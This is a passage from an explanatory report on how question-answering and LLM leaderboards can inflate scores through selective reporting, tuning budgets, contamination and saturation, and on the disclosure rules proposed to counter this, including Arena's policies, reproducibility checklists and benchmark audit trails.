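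- **Frequency of battles.** The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they also said it was good if private testing helps companies build models that millions of people prefer. That is a reasonable defence of testing, but testing doesn't require hiding the losing scores. The defence also assumes that the public gets the version voters liked, which didn't happen with Llama 4. According to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Llama 4 Maverick model on the leaderboard was an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. The Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the downloadable version.

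### The five recommendations and what the Arena changed

The audit made five recommendations, and the site has since revised its rules several times. The right-hand column gives Arena's position on each recommendation in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the same position on all five.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
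|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Not adopted. Developers get the results of anonymous tests privately and can withdraw a model during testing. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per company | Not adopted. Companies can test several, subject to the site's capacity. |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. |
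| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking, without favouring some companies | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with exceptions, and the scoring corrects for unequal chances. |
| List all retired models publicly | Adopted. |

The Arena labels uncertain scores instead of banning selection. LMArena's (2025) May policy marked a score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten variants at once, until the model had received 2,000 new votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a "preliminary" label has applied since September 2025 to any model that was tested anonymously and then released, however many variants the company tried. The current policy requires "enough fresh votes" before the label is removed, but does not specify how many or whether the earlier votes then drop out of the score.

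According to Arena's note on its ranking method, the site now also publishes a rank spread, which is the best and worst rank a model could have, given the margins of error of all the scores. This helps readers see when two models are effectively tied, but it doesn't correct for selection, because the margins of error are calculated as if each score were the only one the company had obtained.

When a model appears on the site shortly before its official release, its developer must now confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two versions differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. This rule addresses the Llama 4 problem.

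Arena, which runs the leaderboard, is now a company and reports annualised revenue of $100 million, so it too has a commercial stake in how people see the leaderboard, a bigger one than when the audit appeared.

### What carries over to question answering

An Arena score measures which answers voters prefer, not how many questions a model answers correctly. Voters may prefer a clear, confident answer without checking whether it is true. Arena used search agents to check more than 2 million claims from models' answers, and in July 2026 it introduced an optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%. Human preference and factual accuracy were weakly related, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy increased.

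The best-of-many effect applies to any leaderboard where a team can submit repeatedly and hide the bad scores. It can last longer in question answering because most benchmarks keep the same questions for years, so a lucky score stays on the leaderboard until somebody tests the system on new ones. The benchmark's owner can limit the effect through submission rules.

Natural Questions has strict submission rules. According to Google's *User FAQ*, each team can make one official attempt every seven days on a hidden test set, and it can't withdraw the attempt or hide the result. Google says the weekly limit is meant to prevent "hill climbing", in which a team gradually adjusts its system to the test scores. A team could still make 52 attempts in a year. If it submitted a different variant each time, and all were equally good with independent errors, the best would score about 1.3 points too high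 on a test of 8,000 questions at 50% accuracy. But the attempts are public, so readers can take them into account.

CodaLab, which has hosted the SQuAD and HotpotQA leaderboards, lets a benchmark's owner limit submissions per period and in total. Its competition software displays each participant's latest submission, even if an earlier one scored higher. Teams therefore do not automatically get their highest score listed, but they can still stop after a lucky score or resubmit their best variant.

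### Years of repeated testing on SQuAD

SQuAD allows a direct test of how much repeated use inflates scores. Its owners run submitted programs on a hidden test set, so they can rerun old systems on new questions, as Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) pointed out in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*.

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 submitted systems on 7,938 new questions about Wikipedia articles. They collected the questions from paid online workers, closely following the original procedure, and ran each system with its original settings. If years of competition had fitted systems to the old test set, the later, higher-scoring ones should have done little better than earlier ones on the new questions.

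Scores fell by only 1.5 F1 points on average, and progress on the old test carried over almost fully to the new one. XLNet dropped from 95.1 to 92.3 but stayed in first place. When the researchers answered the questions themselves, their score fell by about as much, from 95.1 to 92.4, so the new questions were probably a little harder. They found no evidence that repeated testing had inflated the scores.

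The study couldn't have detected a small effect, though, because the new scores had margins of error of about 0.6 points and the new questions differed slightly in difficulty. At 77% accuracy on SQuAD's 9,533 test questions, choosing the best of ten equally good systems would raise a score by at most about 0.7 points. A gain of that size could still decide first place when the leading scores are only 0.2 points apart, as they are for XLNet and a variant called XLNet-123.

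Scores on SQuAD's public development questions also closely matched those on the hidden test, even though researchers had used the development questions heavily to choose between models. The only exceptions were three systems that had been trained on the development questions. The comparison therefore revealed direct contamination but little effect from ordinary reuse.

A change in the type of text had a much larger effect than test reuse. The same systems lost an average of 14.0 points on questions about Reddit posts and 17.4 on questions about Amazon reviews, while the researchers' own scores fell by about 3 points on each. The SQuAD result is reassuring for large benchmarks with hidden tests, but selection could still be a serious problem on small ones such as GPQA Diamond, where the best of ten equally good variants could gain more than five points.

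## What papers and leaderboards have been asked to report

The best-of-many effect also occurs within a single laboratory. A team can try dozens of settings for its own system and only two or three for the baseline, and the results table will not show the difference. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several ways to reveal such differences. Most of the proposals are for language processing or machine learning in general, so they also apply to question answering.

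### Tuning budgets

Before training a system, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. They usually train several versions with different settings, score each one on the development set (also called the validation set), and publish the test score of the version that did best there.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed using the scores of the other versions as well. Their measure, expected validation performance, is the best validation score someone should expect after trying n random combinations of settings:

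expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the scores v that the team obtained. P(V ≤ v) is the share of those scores at or below v, and P(V < v) is the share strictly below it. The bracketed term is the probability that the best of n random draws equals v.

In an invented example, system A scores 38, 42, 45, 47 and 54 in five trials, and system B scores 47, 48, 48, 48 and 49. If someone makes three trials of A, the chance that the best one is 54 is 1³ − 0.8³, or 0.488. The same calculation for the other scores gives

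0.488 × 54 + 0.296 × 47 + 0.152 × 45 + 0.056 × 42 + 0.008 × 38 = 49.8

| Trials | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 48.5 |
| 5 | 51.5 | 48.7 |

An ordinary results table would list 54 for A and 49 for B. The curve also shows that B is the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, the two are about level at two trials, and A is ahead from three onwards. Drawing the curve takes no extra experiments, because the team already has the scores.

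Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with real systems. In classifying film reviews, a simple statistical model beat a neural network for up to ten tuning trials, but the neural network did better after that. They also estimated how much tuning was needed to reach published scores. BiDAF, a well-known reading-comprehension system, needed 55 random trials, or about 18 days on one graphics processor, before its expected best score on SQuAD matched the published one. BiDAF's developers had not described their tuning.

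In another case, the paper introducing the SciTail benchmark had compared its own model with three baselines. The simplest baseline needed two trials to match its published score, and the paper's own model needed 20. With more trials, all four models scored well above their published figures, and their ranking depended on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues had to guess the ranges of settings to search because the original paper didn't give them, and other ranges could have changed these numbers.

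Readers who know the tuning budgets can also judge which comparisons to trust. If a lightly tuned system beats a heavily tuned one, tuning the winner more can't reverse the result, but if the heavily tuned system wins, its lead may come from the tuning.

The main objection is that the formula assumes random, independent trials, but many researchers tune by hand, and each result influences what they try next. An equal number of trials also doesn't mean equal effort, because people already know which settings suit a popular method. Dodge and colleagues accept this and say there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, so they ask for better reporting rather than equal budgets.

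The compute required is another problem. At the rates Zhao, Ding and colleagues reported for training search agents, fifty trials of one method would take between 2,400 and 40,000 processor-hours.

When the proposal appeared, few researchers published even the information needed to draw such a curve. In a random sample of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a major conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

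### A dispute over the estimate

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula gives values that are too low on average. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once, so the best score turns up less often than it would in n different trials. Their alternative averages the best score from each possible set of n different trials.

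The two formulas can rank the systems differently. For two trials in the invented example, the original formula puts B ahead by 0.2 points, while the alternative puts A ahead, 48.9 to 48.4.

In simulations based on real tuning results for document classifiers, Tang and colleagues found that with 25 trials available, the original formula wrongly put the weaker network ahead for budgets of 20 to 25. They also found that the usual margins of error for the curve, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20 trials.

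Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They agreed that their formula is biased but showed that the unbiased one varies more from one set of trials to the next. In their simulation, the original formula had a lower mean squared error. They then repeatedly drew random subsets of 15 to 30 from 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers, one clearly better than the other. The unbiased formula led to the wrong choice of classifier more often than the original.

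In that last test, the budget was always the full number of trials drawn, so the unbiased estimate was the best score observed, which is what most papers already publish. The experiment is therefore also evidence that comparing best scores picks the wrong system more often than comparing smoothed scores does, though it covers only one pair of classifiers on one task.

The choice of formula matters little when a team has run many more trials than the budget it wants to estimate performance for. At 100 trials, the formulas gave very similar curves. A team that publishes every score lets readers apply whichever formula they prefer.

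### Conference checklists

In 2019 NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that hosted EfficientQA, began requiring authors to complete a reproducibility checklist stating what they had reported. The main language-processing conferences followed in 2020 with a checklist based on the work of Dodge and colleagues. Its standard wording includes the number of trials, the ranges searched and summary statistics such as the mean and variance, but not the expected-performance curve.

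NeurIPS now rejects a paper without review if it has no checklist, according to the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), an unrelated paper on language models. Authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "NA" and add a justification of one or two sentences. The conference publishes the answers with the paper.

Authors don't have to do everything on the checklist. For the 2024 conference, researchers tested a language model that checked authors' answers before submission. Under its instructions, printed in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors could answer "No" if they gave a proper justification, such as error bars requiring too much computation.

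In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed the checklists that authors filled in for 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Dodge had helped to design the checklist. Authors answered "Yes" to 62.7% of the items, and the answers hardly changed across the four conferences. Reporting rates were higher than in the 2018 sample for eight of the ten items that the researchers could compare, so the checklist may have helped. But the 2018 figures came from people reading the papers, while the later ones came from authors describing their own work.

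Authors' answers can overstate what a paper provides. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the figure falls to 27.7% if we count only the claims that at least one reviewer confirmed. In the language-processing data, 45.9% claimed to link to code. If those authors overstated at the same rate, the true share was about a third. Missing code is a serious problem for comparisons, and it is why nobody could trace the weak BM25 baseline in the DPR paper.

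Submissions with more "Yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with "Yes" to every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked every box without checking. At two of the conferences, 77% of reviewers found the checklist somewhat or very useful.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklist answers to make authors more accountable. The EMNLP 2025 conference did so, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the checklists of 3,214 accepted papers. This newer form has 23 questions, many of them about ethics. Four are about experiments, and one of those asks whether a result is from a single run, an average or a maximum, which readers need to know to judge a best-of-many score.

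The questions on experiments had some of the highest rates of "Yes" answers, and authors who answered "No" to them usually gave fuller reasons than elsewhere on the form. Over the whole form, about 45% of the justifications for a "No" in the main conference track were empty or ten words or shorter. Word count is a rough test, since "error bars would cost too much" is a usable reason in six words. Contradictions are clearer evidence of carelessness. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, or 15.5%, authors answered "No" to a general question and "Yes" to one that depended on it. (The abstract gives 6%.)

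Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the form should block contradictory answers and reject empty ones. Neither change would show whether a "Yes" is true. A "Yes" comes with a reference to a section of the paper, but Jinnath and Zhao found cases where that section didn't address the question. Reviewers would have to check each reference, and they seldom have the time.

### A checklist for benchmark makers

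System papers can't report what a benchmark's makers never measured. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. The reviewers filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and with a language model, and 29 experts read the remaining papers. The final set was 445 papers, each introducing a new or substantially changed benchmark.

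| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used exact match for at least some scoring | 81.3% |
| Used exact match only | 40.7% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |
| Compared models with error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so small differences between such percentages mean little. The 16.0% is low even allowing for that disagreement.

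The team made eight recommendations, two of which deal directly with comparisons between papers. One is that benchmark makers prepare for contamination by including a test for leaked questions, keeping some questions unpublished, and checking whether the source material is already in common training data. The other is that they report the sample size, show that it is large enough to detect the differences of interest, and publish an error estimate with every main score.

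Bean and colleagues applied the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They approve of its size and of how its makers repeated runs and reported standard deviations. They would add a held-out set of problems and a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find a benchmark's files in their training data and remove them. A canary string would probably not have prevented the contamination of Soofi S, which trained on paraphrases and translations.

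These recommendations are too recent to show up in many benchmarks, and following them is voluntary. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, but they ask makers to include the completed checklist in an appendix and explain what they skipped. An error estimate also has limited value if other conditions differ. A reader couldn't learn from precise margins on two Search-R1 scores that the agents had used different search limits.

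### Records of a test run

A run record gives the details of each system in the same layout, whereas a checklist usually tells readers where to find them. Dodge and colleagues printed a short run record for every model they tuned. The record for the neural network in their film-review test lists the graphics processor, the 50 random trials, the best validation accuracy (40.5%), the average training time (39 seconds), a link to the code, and the range and best value of each setting. The record for the simple statistical model has the same fields. That model reached 39.8% and trained in 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, so readers can see that the neural network scored 0.7 points higher but took about 25 times as long to train.

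Papers and leaderboards should report more details for a question-answering system than for a text classifier. For a search agent, they should also report the corpus, retriever, search limit, request format and starting model. For a commercial model, they should also report the exact version, prompt, token budget, number of attempts per question and cost.

The most useful thing to report may be whether the model answered each question correctly. These results are required for McNemar's test, and a later team could use them to rescore the model without questions that turn out to have leaked. If they had been public, Qin, Xie and colleagues could have calculated an Anti-Hack score without rerunning every benchmark, although they would still have needed the models to find the leaked questions.

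Shared testing software makes such records easier to produce because it already holds most of the settings. Bean and colleagues mention one example, Inspect, which the AI Security Institute released in 2024. Using the same software also removes some differences between teams, such as how they extract an answer from a model's text.

Some papers, such as the one on *Dhara Bench*, already publish part of this, but there is little evidence on how widely others do so, and most of it concerns code. The NAACL 2022 language-processing conference gave badges to papers with public code, and 24.3% of papers opted in, according to Magnusson and colleagues.

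Complete records of how two systems were tested don't make the tests equal. If one agent searched Google and another searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the records would show the mismatch, but the scores would be just as hard to compare. Records also don't let researchers rerun a commercial model that its owner has since changed or withdrawn. A paper that copies a baseline's score can report only the test details given in the original paper.

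### Baseline disclosures in LODESTAR

The 2026 paper on LODESTAR is a good example of what authors can do within an ordinary paper. The system has a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer the question once from each of ten retrieved passages, then keeps the answer whose first word the model was most confident about. A misleading passage can make the model confident in a wrong answer, so the team trained a short piece of prompt text that makes the model less confident when a passage is misleading.

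The LODESTAR paper compares its method with 14 published ones on about 1,000 questions from each of five benchmarks. All the methods used the same ten passages, language model and answer prompt, and differed only in how they chose a passage. Each baseline used the strongest settings that its paper or released code supports, and an appendix lists the remaining departures from the official code.

These are some of the average F1 scores in the paper's main comparison:

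| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 32.7 |
| Retriever's top passage | 47.7 |
| Semantic entropy, a published measure of uncertainty | 51.0 |
| Most certain answer, without the trained text | 51.5 |
| GEPA, a published prompt optimiser | 51.6 |
| LODESTAR, average of three training runs | 53.4 |
| Best of the ten passages, chosen with hindsight | 72.9 |

The fourth row is important for judging the method. LODESTAR beats semantic entropy by 2.4 points, but taking the most certain answer accounts for about half a point of that. *LODESTAR* attributes the other 1.9 points to the trained text.

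The team also guarded against selective reporting. It lists all three training runs (53.4, 52.8 and 53.9) and notes that the weakest lost to a baseline on one benchmark. Every run uses the text as it stood after a fixed 300 training steps, so the team couldn't pick a step that happened to score well. It compared LODESTAR's average with the strongest run of GEPA and of another prompt optimiser, which favours those baselines. One more method scored 27.2, worse than choosing a passage at random. The team reported that result but left the method out of the ranking.

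Some doubts remain despite the disclosures. Several baselines were designed for other purposes, such as detecting invented facts or checking whether a text was in a model's training data, and the team adapted them to choose passages. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they work for their original purposes. The three training runs differ only in the order and grouping of the same training questions, so the variation between them probably understates how much the results of a fresh attempt could differ.

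### An audit trail for every leaderboard

A paper's authors can describe their own test in full and still be relying on a faulty benchmark. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, anyone who publishes a leaderboard score would also publish:

- how people checked the benchmark and what they removed
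- any requirements that the scoring applies without stating them in the task
- what the makers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report or change request and runs the software project's own tests on its solution. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped recommending it in February 2026, after finding that some tests rejected correct solutions over unstated details, others checked for behaviour the task never mentioned, and the tasks had leaked.

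OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, it withdrew that advice too, after an audit in which five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Ganhotra writes that in both cases OpenAI published its conclusion but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate old scores.

Question-answering evaluations have similar faults. Exact-match scoring, for example, imposes an unstated requirement on wording. The EfficientQA organisers came close to meeting Ganhotra's fifth item when they published human-marked scores both for all questions and for only the unambiguous ones. Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp results address some of the same issues.

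Companies have only partly adopted the idea. OpenAI notes on its launch page for GPT-5.5 that laboratories have seen evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic notes on its launch page for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks flagged some coding tasks. Ganhotra objects that the companies still publish the scores. The Arena has also rejected the audit's most demanding recommendation, which was to publish every variant's score.

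The main difficulty with an audit is the work involved, because it needs specialists and can go out of date as soon as a new model trains on newer web pages. Publishing detailed verdicts can also spread the test's contents, a risk that Han, Mankikar and colleagues noted about public search logs. A benchmark's owner could reduce that risk by publishing the verdicts under question numbers, without the questions, and others could still recalculate a score. But an audit of the questions can't correct for differences in compute or search tools.

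### Private tests

Instead of documenting leaks, a benchmark's owner can keep the questions secret, which Bean and colleagues recommend for part of each benchmark. However, in a study of 60 text benchmarks, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close together to be told apart.

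Their measure uses the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, on a test of n questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE)²)

An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high.

The formula divides by √n, where the ordinary standard error would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, but it greatly exaggerates the uncertainty. If the top model scores 94% and the fifth 90% on 10,000 questions, the gap is more than ten standard errors by the ordinary calculation, and the index is practically zero. With √n, the index is 0.34, which the study classes as moderate saturation. When they reran the analysis with the ordinary n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same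 class, though their order changed little. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on this choice.

The evidence on private tests is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all public benchmarks saturated but only a quarter of private ones did, a sample of four private benchmarks would still contain two or more saturated ones about a quarter of the time, and privacy would seem to make no difference. The study gives no good reason to think that private tests last longer, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit either.

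Saturation is also a separate problem from contamination. A secret test can saturate because the best models have mastered the task, and its scores would still reflect their ability. Contamination that affects only one model can even make a benchmark look less saturated, as it did when ERNIE pulled ahead of competing models on GPQA.

Akhtar and colleagues found that age and test size were the factors most consistently linked to saturation. The link with age is modest and not statistically significant. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years. The link with size is partly built into the formula, because uncertainty shrinks as the test gets larger. Using longer tests is still sensible, since they separate close models better.

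They advise benchmark makers to write more questions, publish error estimates, replace or rotate hidden questions from time to time, and decide in advance when to retire the benchmark. As with AntiLeakBench, new questions make older scores harder to compare with newer ones.

The effect of keeping a test secret depends on who holds it. SQuAD's owners run the submitted systems themselves, so researchers could retest old ones on new questions. Outsiders have no such check when a company tests its own models on its own secret questions. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's internal coding test, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and no details of the questions, so nobody outside OpenAI can use the scores in a comparison.

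### Rankings when scores don't carry over

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and author of a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. He also argues that a ranking can stay useful even when the scores behind it are not. A model that scores 90% on a benchmark may do much worse on new questions, but it will often still beat the models it beat on the benchmark.

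Some benchmark faults, such as wrong reference answers or questions easier than those people really ask, move all the scores in the same direction and may hardly change the ranking. The SQuAD retest is good evidence of this for question answering, since progress on the old test largely carried over to the new questions.

The argument holds only when the same faults affect every model. A leak that mainly helps one model, as ERNIE's did, can change the ranking, and so can differences in request format or token budget. Rankings built from scores in different papers are especially unreliable, because each system may have had its own corpus, metric and limits.

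Rankings are also unreliable near the top, where scores are closest and readers care most about the order. If the best five models are statistically tied, results on a few questions can change their order. A leaderboard can avoid false precision by giving each model a range of possible ranks, as the Arena now does. For someone choosing between two search agents, a range of ranks from tests under one set-up is more useful than an exact score copied from another paper. But someone who needs to know how often the chosen agent will be wrong needs the score itself.
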